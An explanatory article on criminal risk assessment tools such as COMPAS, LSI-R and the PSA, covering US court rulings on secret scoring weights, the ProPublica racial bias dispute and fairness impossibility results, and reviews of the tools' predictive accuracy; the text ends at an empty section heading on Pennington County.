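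Secret weights also make it hard to spot double counting. Horne gave Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment as separate reasons for ruling out probation, and later said that the assessment had reinforced the others. But the assessment was based partly on Loomis's arrests and his failures on probation and parole. If those facts produced most of the score, it added little to what Horne already knew, but no one could tell how much it added without knowing the weights.

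Still, Loomis was a poor test case. His lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The justices could therefore uphold it without deciding what to do when a score had clearly lengthened a defendant's sentence.

Horne's statement that the scores had made no difference also helped the state a great deal. He may well have been right, but a judge is not the best witness to what influenced him, and Loomis was already challenging the sentence when Horne made the statement. The judge in Paul Zilly's case said he would probably have given a shorter sentence without COMPAS. Under the *Loomis* rules, that admission would have exposed an improper use of the score, so a judge's sentence is less likely to be overturned on appeal if he says less about how the score affected it.

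### Can a judge act on the warnings?

The Wisconsin warnings give judges reason to doubt a COMPAS score but not the information they would need to adjust it. For example, a judge who learns that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin doesn't know whether an 8 should really be a 6 or a 9.

The warning about race, which rests partly on ProPublica's analysis of Broward County, is especially hard to use. It doesn't include the size of the problem or a way to tell whether the problem affected the defendant in court. A judge who lowered Black defendants' scores to compensate would be treating people differently by race, which would raise a separate constitutional problem.

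A judge can still give a score very little weight. An Iowa judge did so in the case of Demetrias Martin, who was convicted of robbery. She said she could weigh his risk assessment only "minimally" because she didn't know which factors had produced it. That protects a defendant from an unexplained high score, but a judge could just as reasonably ignore an unexplained low one. The warnings may persuade judges to set COMPAS aside, but they don't give a judge who wants to use it any way to correct it.

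### Indiana and Kansas

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took some of its reasoning from the Indiana Supreme Court's *Malenchik v. State* (2010). Anthony Malenchik, who was about 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He scored 41 on the LSI-R, in the high-risk range, and another questionnaire indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The trial judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

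The Indiana justices upheld the sentence and were more enthusiastic about risk tools than their Wisconsin colleagues would be. They encouraged trial judges to use the tools where appropriate, and rejected a lower court's view that scores undercut individual sentencing. But they held that a score is neither an aggravating circumstance, which justifies a harsher sentence, nor a mitigating one, which justifies a more lenient sentence. A score cannot determine the overall length of a sentence, but it can help a judge decide how the defendant should serve it, including how much of it to suspend, which affects how long the defendant spends in prison.

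The rule also stops defendants from using a low score as a mitigating circumstance. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a companion case in which a man convicted of child molesting complained that the trial judge had not counted his relatively low LSI-R score in his favour. Under *Malenchik*, the judge did not have to count it. A defendant may still cite a low score when asking for a suspended sentence or better conditions.

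Malenchik also complained that defence lawyers did not get the scoring sheets before sentencing. The court replied that he would see the results in the presentence report and could dispute them with other evidence. That is a poor answer for the LSI-R, because staff make many subjective judgements when scoring it, and a lawyer has to see those judgements to dispute them. For example, staff rate parts of a person's life on a scale that runs from no need for improvement to "a very clear and strong need for improvement".

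Seven years later, in *State v Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals gave a defendant much more. John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and state guidelines called for probation. Community corrections, rather than court services officers, could supervise him only if he scored at least moderate risk on the LSI-R, and he scored high. His lawyer thought the score was wrong, since Walls had only non-violent misdemeanours on his record and no drug or alcohol problem. The lawyer asked for the completed assessment but received only the cover page.

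The trial judge refused to order more disclosure. A Kansas law gives defence lawyers access to the presentence report and "other diagnostic reports", but the judge reasoned that the assessment was not a diagnostic report because only a medical provider can make a diagnosis. The appeals court held that the assessment was part of the presentence report, so Walls was entitled to all the questions, his answers and the points for each. It also held that withholding them violated due process, because state law had required the judge to use the score and Walls had no way to challenge it. The court threw out the sentence and ordered a new hearing.

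Unlike Loomis's lawyer, Walls's lawyer could see the points for each answer and tell how much a mistake affected the score. But Walls had not asked for proprietary material, and the court excluded it from its order, so the opinion does not directly help a defendant who needs a vendor's secret weights. The court also did not designate the opinion for publication, which limits its value as precedent.

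### Iowa

Iowa's courts have mostly decided these cases on procedure. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court ruled on three defendants whose presentence reports included results from the Iowa Risk Revised tool. In one of the cases, *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (Iowa Judicial Branch, 2018), an appeals court had ruled for Gordon because no statute or administrative rule specifically authorised judges to use such tools. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that Gordon should have raised his due process objection at sentencing and that the record contained too little information to decide whether his lawyer had been incompetent in failing to raise it.

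The other two defendants lost on the same reasoning. One, in the Iowa Supreme Court's *State v. Buesing* (2018), had been sentenced to up to 15 years for two thefts. The other, Montez Guise, had pleaded guilty to burglary under a deal in which prosecutors recommended probation, but the judge gave him up to ten years in prison. According to the Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa v. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), the presentence report had only one sentence on the tool, which said officials should supervise him "at an intensive level". The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) quotes law professor Doug Berman, who called the three rulings a dodge.

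Justice Brent Appel agreed that Guise should have objected, but wrote separately about what a fair challenge would require. He said Iowa law does not allow bare conclusions to be "mounted on spikes and paraded around our courtrooms" without statistical context. He asked whether the tool counted arrests that had not led to convictions. Iowa judges may not hold such arrests against a defendant directly, but a score based on them could do so indirectly.

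Appel also described practical obstacles to challenging a score. Defendants usually see the presentence report only a few days before the hearing. A serious challenge requires an expert, and a poor defendant needs the court's approval to hire one. The hearing might then be delayed for weeks. A defendant who hopes for probation but is in jail awaiting sentencing would have to stay there longer to dispute the score.

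Six years later, another defendant, Demetrias Martin, objected in time but still lost in the Iowa Supreme Court (*State of Iowa v. Martin*, 2024). He was serving 25 years for robbery. A new law let the judge reduce the share he had to serve before parole from 70% to as little as 50%, or from 17.5 years to 12.5, and required her to consider a validated risk assessment among other factors. Iowa legislators had tied a score to the minimum time in prison, which the Wisconsin and Indiana courts had tried to prevent.

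Martin's report rated him at high risk of violent reoffending but didn't explain why. His lawyer complained that he didn't know the questions, the answers, or whether anyone had adjusted the tool for the local population. The judge kept the minimum at 70%, mainly because of the crime's effect on the victim and the community. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Martin had presented no evidence of "actual unsoundness" in the assessment.

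The justices had a point, since Martin's lawyer had had the presentence report for about two months and could have called its author as a witness or asked for a delay. But the ruling requires a defendant to find a fault in a tool before he knows how it works. The report's author could perhaps explain Martin's answers, but might know nothing about how the developers had chosen the weights. The court also left open what a state must do to show that a tool is "validated", because Martin's lawyer had not raised that question at the hearing.

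Later Iowa defendants have had no more success. Ryan Allen objected that his assessment counted him as unemployed because he had no job before prison, although he now had one inside. An appeals court let his sentence stand (Iowa Judicial Branch, 2025). In another 2025 appeal, the defendant lost because he had not raised his challenge properly in the trial court (Iowa Judicial Branch, 2025).

### Suing for the formula in New York

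The prisoners in *Flores v. Stanford* got further than any of these defendants because they brought a civil lawsuit. Civil cases allow discovery, in which each side can demand documents that might bear on its claims. Defendants at a sentencing hearing cannot demand documents as broadly.

Their claims also differed from Loomis's. The US Supreme Court has held that people serving life for crimes they committed as children must have a meaningful chance of release if they mature and reform. The prisoners argued that the parole board was using COMPAS scores without knowing how the tool weighed their youth. In 2019 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York let them pursue these claims under the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment, and the Fourteenth, which guarantees due process. It dismissed their other claims and their request for an injunction.

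Northpointe objected that the weights hardly mattered to the case, since only one of the eight prisoners then named in it had a high score. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this argument in 2021 because a tool could wrongly penalise someone for being young even if other facts kept their total score low.

The group of named prisoners changed in 2022. In February 2023 the court refused for the time being to let the new group sue on behalf of everyone in their position, and told the two sides to discuss a settlement. *Flores* therefore sets a precedent on access to the formula, but not on whether COMPAS violates anyone's rights.

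A defendant can make some challenges without knowing the tool's weights. EPIC (2022) argued in a court brief that the LS/CMI was unlikely to be accurate for people sentenced to life as juveniles, because nothing indicated that its developers had considered the circumstances of this group. A lawyer can make that argument if the developer says which people it studied.

### What lawyers propose, and what is settled

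The protective order in *Flores* is the obvious model for handling secret weights. But such an order is of little use at sentencing unless the defendant also has what Appel calls for, enough time and money for an expert. He would bar the state from using a score if the defendant had no adequate chance to challenge it. Abrahamson's proposal costs less because it requires only that judges explain their view of the tool, but judges who don't understand COMPAS won't be able to explain much.

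The simplest reform is to give every defendant the complete assessment that Walls won, with the points for each answer. If a vendor won't release the points, staff could recalculate the score with the disputed answer corrected. Neither step requires an expert, and both would catch the kind of error that Rodríguez found.

The right to accurate information at sentencing is settled throughout the country. How it applies to risk scores varies by state, because the US Supreme Court has not ruled on the question:

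| State | What its courts have held |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Judges may consider COMPAS despite the secret weights, with the limits and warnings from *Loomis* |
| Indiana | Scores can help shape how someone serves a sentence, but are not aggravating or mitigating circumstances |
| Kansas | An unpublished appeals ruling gives a defendant his full LSI-R answers and points, but no proprietary material |
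| Iowa | A defendant must object at sentencing and present evidence that the assessment is unsound |

None of these rulings gives a defendant a constitutional right to see a vendor's weights. *Loomis* also left open whether using sex in a risk score violates equal protection.

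## Was COMPAS biased against Black defendants?

The answer depends on which defendants one compares. In Broward County, Florida, Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score were rearrested at about the same rate, and the company cites this in its defence. But among defendants who were not rearrested, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been scored medium or high risk, and this is ProPublica's main evidence of bias. Researchers soon proved that when one group has a higher rearrest rate than another, a tool can't normally avoid both kinds of disparity.

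### ProPublica's test

ProPublica began its 2016 article with two arrests near Fort Lauderdale. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. Borden's record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours, while Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

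These two cases prove little about bias, and the full data is better evidence. Age alone probably explains much of the gap between the two scores, and a reporter with thousands of cases can find two that fit almost any story.

The reporters chose Broward because it is a large county that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. As Larson and colleagues explain, they asked the sheriff's office for two years of scores and received them for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%.

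They counted people as reoffending if they were arrested within two years and booked into jail for a crime committed after the one that had led to the assessment. They based this on Northpointe's own guide, which said the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. They left out traffic tickets, some violations of local ordinances and arrests for missing court.

Their main comparison covers 7,214 people of all races. They counted any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS calls medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. These are the results for the two largest groups:

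| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest among people scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest among people scored 4 or less | 35% | 29% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, low scores were more common for white defendants, nearly half of whom had one.

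COMPAS did worse at predicting violence. Only 20% of people with a medium or high score on the violence scale were arrested for a new violent crime, and ProPublica called the score "remarkably unreliable". That is a little harsh, because the rate was 11% for everyone in this comparison and 8% for people with low scores, so the scale did separate more dangerous people from less dangerous ones. Still, a judge who read a medium or high score as a forecast of violence would have been wrong four times out of five. The racial gap in false positive rates was similar to the one for crime in general, at 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

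The reporters also tested whether criminal records explained the gap. They found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex and record who had the same outcome. For scores that rated the risk of violent crime, the figure was 77%.

### What the company and its defenders replied

Northpointe disputed the analysis using a different test, predictive parity. A tool passes if people it labels high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the Broward data and agreed that COMPAS roughly passes, whether the high-risk cutoff is a score of 5 or a higher score.

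The most detailed defence came from outside the company. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants in 2016. (This Flores is a California academic, unconnected with the prisoners' lawsuit in New York.) They asked whether a given score goes with the same arrest rate for both races. These are the shares with a new arrest:

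| COMPAS category | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

In each COMPAS risk category, Black defendants were arrested again slightly more often than white defendants. If COMPAS had exaggerated Black defendants' risk, they would have been arrested less often than white defendants in the same category. The AUC was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Flores and colleagues found that adding race to a person's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction.

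Flores and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but they were also arrested again more often, which is what the scores are meant to predict. Psychologists and educators use the same standard to judge whether an exam is biased, and the researchers complained that ProPublica had ignored it.

Some of their other criticisms are good. ProPublica had based its claim that the score worked differently for the two races on weak evidence, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance in a sample of more than 10,000 people. They also found it odd that ProPublica had used later arrests to help explain earlier scores, when scores are meant to predict arrests.

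Their complaint about the sample is less convincing. They argued that it was unfair to test the scales on defendants awaiting trial because Northpointe had developed them for people on probation and similar supervision. But Broward County was giving these scores to defendants awaiting trial, and ProPublica wanted to know how they performed there. If the scales were unsuitable for that group, the county shouldn't have been using them for it.

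COMPAS did fail its defenders' own test in Broward County when Larson and colleagues compared men with women. Among people rated high risk, 61% of the men had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48% of the women. The label therefore overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a version for women, but the county didn't use it.

### Problems with the data and the cutoff

The Broward data became a standard test case for fairness researchers, most of whom used ProPublica's files unchanged. Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious mistake in those files. He was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission but did the study independently.

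ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016. For someone assessed in November 2014, they covered less than 17 months, too short a time to show whether that person would go two years without a new arrest. The reporters correctly dropped people with less than two years of records if they had no new arrest, but wrongly kept 998 who did. Without those 998, the two-year rate of new arrests falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

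The mistake did not affect ProPublica's best-known result, the false positive rate, because that rate depends only on people with no new arrest and the mistake added none. Barenstein found that the false negative rate hardly changed either. But the share of higher-risk labels that turned out right would fall from the 61% ProPublica reported for all defendants to about 52%, given the corrected base rate and the same false negative rate. Predictive parity compares this share across groups, so the mistake matters more for Northpointe's side of the argument. Flores and colleagues used the same files, so their arrest rates are probably too high as well. The comparison between races could still hold if the error inflated both groups' rates by similar amounts.

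The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists other faults in the data, including clerical errors and incorrectly matched records. Northpointe also pointed out that the data lack several of the facts COMPAS uses. This makes ProPublica's 45% figure hard to interpret. COMPAS does not use race, so the remaining difference must come from facts correlated with race, some of which may be missing from the data. ProPublica's broad age groups may also have hidden part of the effect of age, since Black defendants tend to be younger than white defendants, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note.

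Chouldechova ran a similar test, using age in years, only on people with no new arrest. The odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. So age and record explain much of the gap, but not all.

Critics also objected to the cutoff. Flores and colleagues argued that a score of 5, which is only "medium" risk, should not count as a prediction of crime. ProPublica counted medip scores because, according to Northpointe's guide, they get more attention from supervision agencies, as high scores do. A stricter cutoff does not remove the disparity. When Flores and colleagues counted only scores of 8 to 10, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap was smaller in percentage points, but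 the Black rate was almost three times the white rate instead of about twice. The stricter cutoff also missed 62% of the Black defendants and 80% of the white defendants who had a new arrest.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica measured the share of people with no new arrest who had received a high score, while Northpointe measured the share of people with a high score who had a new arrest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both were right because they measured different things, which can't both be equal across groups with different base rates of rearrest.

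Chouldechova showed why with one equation, which holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate of new arrests.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who have a new arrest.
- FNR is the false negative rate.

Suppose a court uses a tool to score two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 50% will be arrested again, and in group B, 30% will. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool labels high-risk will be arrested again (PPV = 0.6), and the tool misses 40% of the people who will be arrested again (FNR = 0.4).

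In group A, 500 people will be arrested again, and the tool labels 60% of them, or 300, as high risk. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone labelled high risk, so the tool labels 500 people as high risk in total, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are among the 500 people who will not be arrested again, so the false positive rate is 40%.

In group B, 300 people will have a new arrest, and the tool labels 180 of them high risk. It must label 300 people high risk in total, so 120 of the labels are wrong. Since 700 people in the group will have no new arrest, the false positive rate is only about 17%.

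| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will have a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 120 |
| People who will have no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool has no information about anyone's group, and nobody designed it to be harsher on group A. The difference comes entirely from the base rates. More people in group A reoffend, so more are labeled high risk, and the wrong labels fall on a smaller number of people who would not have reoffended.

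According to the equation, the developers could remove the gap while keeping the label 60% accurate in both groups by lowering group A's false positive rate to 17%, but the tool would then miss 74% of the people in group A who will have a new arrest. Chouldechova found a similar result for COMPAS, where the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%.

Developers could instead let the label mean different things in the two groups. If group B's false positive rate also rose to 40%, and the tool missed the same 40% of new arrests, only 39% of high-risk labels in group B would be right. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take the label less seriously for people in group B, which would bring the disparity back. Chouldechova thinks some version of this may still be best in certain cases, because even a small difference in the label's meaning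 gives developers much more room to even out the error rates. They could create that difference by using a separate cutoff for each race, but then two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

### A more general proof

Chouldechova's equation applies to a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities, such as a 30% chance of a new arrest. They considered three conditions:

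- Calibration within groups: each group has new arrests at the rates its scores predict.
- Balance for the negative class: people who have no new arrest get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

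A little algebra shows why. Let x be the average score of people with a new arrest, and y the average score of people without one. In a calibrated tool, a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so p·x + (1 − p)·y = p. Rearranging gives (1 − p)·y = p·(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for two different values of p, which is possible only if y is 0 and x is 1. Everyone who will have a new arrest would then get a score of 100%, and everyone else would get 0%.

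Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict arrests perfectly. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score would then meet them, but such a tool would be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of the exceptions nearly holds, so accepting small violations does not solve the problem.

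The theorem applies to people as well as software. A judge who estimates each defendant's chance of a new arrest faces the same conflict, so getting rid of COMPAS would not remove it.

### Which measure should count?

People have to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, because no proof can resolve the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend a way to resolve it.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Long (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not a form of unfairness and should not be used to measure fairness. He points out that people who talk about a trade-off between the two measures assume that both capture something important.

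There is good reason to doubt that assumption, because a group's false positive rate depends heavily on whom the police arrest. If police in Broward began jailing thousands of low-risk white people for trivial offences, most of them would get low scores and not be arrested again, so the white false positive rate would fall. COMPAS would then look more biased against Black defendants, although no Black defendant's score or treatment had changed.

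Calibrated scores can still be unfair. A developer could ignore individual differences among Black defendants and give each of them the group's average score. The scores would still be calibrated, since the group as a whole would have new arrests at the predicted rate. But a Black defendant with a clean record would get the same score as one with ten convictions. Northpointe's calibration result therefore rules out one kind of bias but not others.

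The false positive rate also matters because people with high scores may lose their freedom. Chouldechova considered a court that gives everyone labelled low risk a short sentence and everyone labelled high risk a long one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between the races equals the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

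If a high score led to 12 months in jail and a low score to none, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would spend about 2.6 months longer in jail on average than their white counterparts, based on ProPublica's figures. Chouldechova calls this disparate impact, meaning that a policy does unintended and disproportionate harm to one group. If a high score led to job training or drug treatment instead, the people who lost out would be those with wrongly low scores. Among Broward defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have received low scores.

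The choice also depends on how bad each error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that wrongly labelling someone low risk is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high risk. If it is 2.6 times as bad, a court should treat anyone with more than a 28% chance of a new arrest as high risk. In ProPublica's data, even among white defendants with low scores, 29% were arrested again. The court would therefore have to treat almost everybody as high risk, which few people would accept for defendants who haven't been convicted and might be arrested again only for something minor. A new murder would justify a much higher ratio than driving with an expired licence, but ProPublica's main analysis and the COMPAS general recidivism scale treat the two alike.

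### Do the base rates reflect policing?

The argument so far has taken the difference in arrest rates as given, but courts want to predict crime, not arrests. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%, even though the true rates are the same. A tool perfectly calibrated for arrests will then overstate the first group's risk of committing a new crime compared with the second's.

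Chouldechova names her reliance on arrests as a key limitation of her analysis. Police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so many people with no new arrest may have committed a crime. If police catch offenders of one race more often, fairness tests based on arrests could be misleading. Flores and colleagues correctly say that differences in arrest rates describe "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", but their method cannot separate the two.

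The evidence of unequal policing is strongest for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite national figures showing that Black people are about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. They also cite an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. They conclude that COMPAS is biased as a measure of new crimes, though not of new arrests.

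Their case is weaker for violent crime. They report that the races do not differ in violent offending once researchers adjust for poverty, neighbourhood crime and policing. But adjusting for poverty helps explain why people commit crimes. It does not show whether the unadjusted rates, which a tool would have to predict, are equal. Unequal policing probably accounts for some of the 12-point gap in Broward's base rates, but the data can't show how much.

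### Does reducing the disparity cost much safety?

The usual argument that fairness reduces public safety assumes that a court can detain only a limited number of people. To prevent the most crime, the court should detain those with the highest predicted risk, whatever their race. If it has to equalize error rates across races, it will release some higher-risk people and detain some lower-risk people instead. Releasing ten people with a 60% risk of arrest and detaining ten with a 40% risk instead would lead to two extra arrests on average. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued along these lines in 2017 that common definitions of fairness require some sacrifice of public safety.

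Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this trade-off is overstated. They did not have the COMPAS formula, so they trained their own models on the Broward data and adjusted them to meet two definitions of fairness. The first required the model to label equal shares of each group high risk, which cut accuracy by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for everyone else. The second required equal error rates, which cut accuracy by only 6% for Black defendants and raised it slightly for everyone else.

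They also checked the models' labels against records of who had reoffended within two years. These are the numbers of mistakes before and after the adjustment for equal error rates, among 621 Black defendants and 623 others:

| | Black, before | Black, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, did not reoffend | 96 | 27 | 45 | 12 |
| Low-risk label, reoffended | 62 | 133 | 89 | 128 |
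| All mistakes | 158 | 160 | 134 | 140 |

The total number of mistakes barely changed, from 292 to 300, but the adjusted model wrongly labelled 102 fewer people high risk and missed 110 more people who reoffended. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on which error matters more.

The figures are also a poor test of fairness because the adjusted model labelled only about half as many people high risk as the original did. A court could get much of the same effect just by raising the original model's cutoff. The error rates also remained unequal when measured against reoffending. The share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk fell from 27% to 8% for Black defendants and from 10% to 3% for others, so Black non-reoffenders were still almost three times as likely to get that label.

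Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main argument is that accuracy here means predicting arrests rather than crimes, because the "reoffenders" in these records are people with new arrests. If police arrest Black people too readily, some of the additional "reoffenders" that an adjusted model misses were no more dangerous than others whom police left alone. A model that predicts arrests less accurately could then predict crimes just as well, or better. They argue that the adjustment does not reduce safety as long as it is no larger than the bias in arrests.

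That reasoning is sound, but it depends on a quantity nobody has measured well. They estimate that Black people get COMPAS scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and suggest that bias in arrests is a likely cause. They say they accounted for criminal history, but their list of variables includes age, sex, marital status and legal status, and no count of earlier arrests or convictions. People with longer records ought to get higher scores, so the estimate could mostly reflect differences in records.

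Their second argument does not depend on the size of the bias. Other researchers have found that developers can almost always build several models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes, and some of these models will have smaller racial disparities than others. When such a model exists, developers can switch to it without losing accuracy. The impossibility results do not undermine this argument, because a developer can narrow a gap even if no model can treat groups equally by every measure at once.

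Reducing the disparity therefore probably involves a smaller trade-off than the usual argument implies when the tool predicts any new arrest, because that category includes the drug and other minor offences where police have the most choice about whom to arrest. There is less reason to think so when the tool predicts serious violence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest that some records, such as drug arrests, are so racially skewed that developers should not use them to predict reoffending.

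## How accurate are the tools where they are used?

Most tools rank people by risk better than chance, but not by a wide margin, and few studies check whether the predicted percentages are right. Accuracy also varies from place to place and can differ by race. In one South Dakota county, the PSA's score for missing court worked fairly well for white defendants but failed completely for Native American defendants.

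### What the reviews found

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six bail-stage tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy differed little between men and women, and was higher for men in some comparisons and for women in others. It was mostly similar across racial groups, but was notably lower for defendants of colour in three comparisons.

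*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) covered 36 studies of about 598,000 people. It gave most weight to 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no involvement from the tool's developers. The AUCs in those studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

Although these ranges overlap, Desmarais and colleagues call the bail tools' accuracy "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the evidence for the sentencing tools poor to moderate. On a scale common in this field, an AUC of 0.64 is good and anything above 0.70 is excellent, so a county official who reads that a tool has "good" validity should ask for its AUC.

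Independent researchers have hardly tested some widely used tools. Fazel and colleagues found six large independent studies of the LSI-R, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69, but only one of COMPAS. They found no eligible study of Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment, and only the developers had tested Ohio's ORAS. The federal probation tool, the PCRA, had the highest AUC, 0.73, but that figure comes from only two studies.

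Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers typically reported higher AUCs. But Fazel and colleagues also rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias. Many American researchers could see criminal records from only one state, so they counted people who were arrested in another state as not having reoffended. Fazel and colleagues concede that the rating system, which comes from medicine, may be too strict for studies of crime.

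The largest gap in the evidence is on calibration, which is whether outcomes occur at the predicted rate. Only two of the 36 studies reported it, both for the Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sex offences. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

### What a judge can expect

An AUC compares pairs of people, but a judge has one defendant in front of her and wants to know what a high score means. Suppose that 20% of all defendants will have the outcome, and consider the tenth of defendants with the highest scores. If scores follow bell curves of equal width among people with and without the outcome, the AUC determines how many of that riskiest tenth will have it:

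| AUC | Will have the outcome, per 100 | Will not, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 20 | 80 |
| 0.57 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.64 | 37 | 63 |
| 0.73 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 54 | 46 |

*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) reworked figures on released defendants in Kentucky. Most defendants with the worst scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not go on to do what the scores were meant to predict. Among those with the worst score for failure to appear, 32% missed court, compared with about 15% of all defendants. Among those with the worst score for new crime, 26% had new criminal activity, and among those at the top of the violence scale, 4% had new violent activity.

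About two-thirds of the people with the worst possible score for missing court came to every hearing. The score is still informative, because people who receive it are twice as likely as average to miss a date. That seems ample reason to send them reminders or bus tickets, but a much weaker reason to jail them.

Faddoul and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would be correct about 85% of the time on court attendance, and argue that the most accurate policy is therefore to release all defendants. That follows only if jailing someone needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who then misses court or hurts somebody, and few judges would accept that for violence. Still, a Kentucky judge who jailed everyone at the top of the violence scale would have jailed 24 people who would not have been violent for each one who would have been.

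### The people nobody can follow

The Kentucky figures, like the records behind New York's tool, contain no outcomes for people judges kept in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Studying only released defendants can make a tool look less accurate than it is, because judges don't choose whom to jail at random. They can see things that the tool can't, such as a threat to a witness. Suppose 100 defendants have the worst score for missing court, and 60 of them would miss a date if released. The judge questions them and jails 50, including 40 of the 60. Of the 50 she releases, 20 miss court. A researcher who studies only the released people will conclude that the worst score means a 40% risk, when the risk is 60%.

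The error can also go the other way. If the judge is swayed by a defendant's manner and tends to jail the safer people, the released group will be riskier than defendants as a whole. If she sets bail and only people with money get out, the effect depends on how money relates to risk. Researchers validating a tool can't determine which of these happened from the released defendants' records alone.

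The simplest way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score, but this ignores whatever else the judge saw. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a better method by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose study of boosted decision trees the Department of Justice cites. In the data Kleinberg's team used, courts assigned cases at random to judges, some of whom were much more lenient than others. The team could therefore use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team had to try a range of assumptions.

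Another problem is that courts often supervise high-scoring defendants more closely when releasing them. If the supervision works, fewer of them miss court, and the tool appears to have overestimated their risk. Most local studies don't adjust for either problem.

### The PSA in Pennington County

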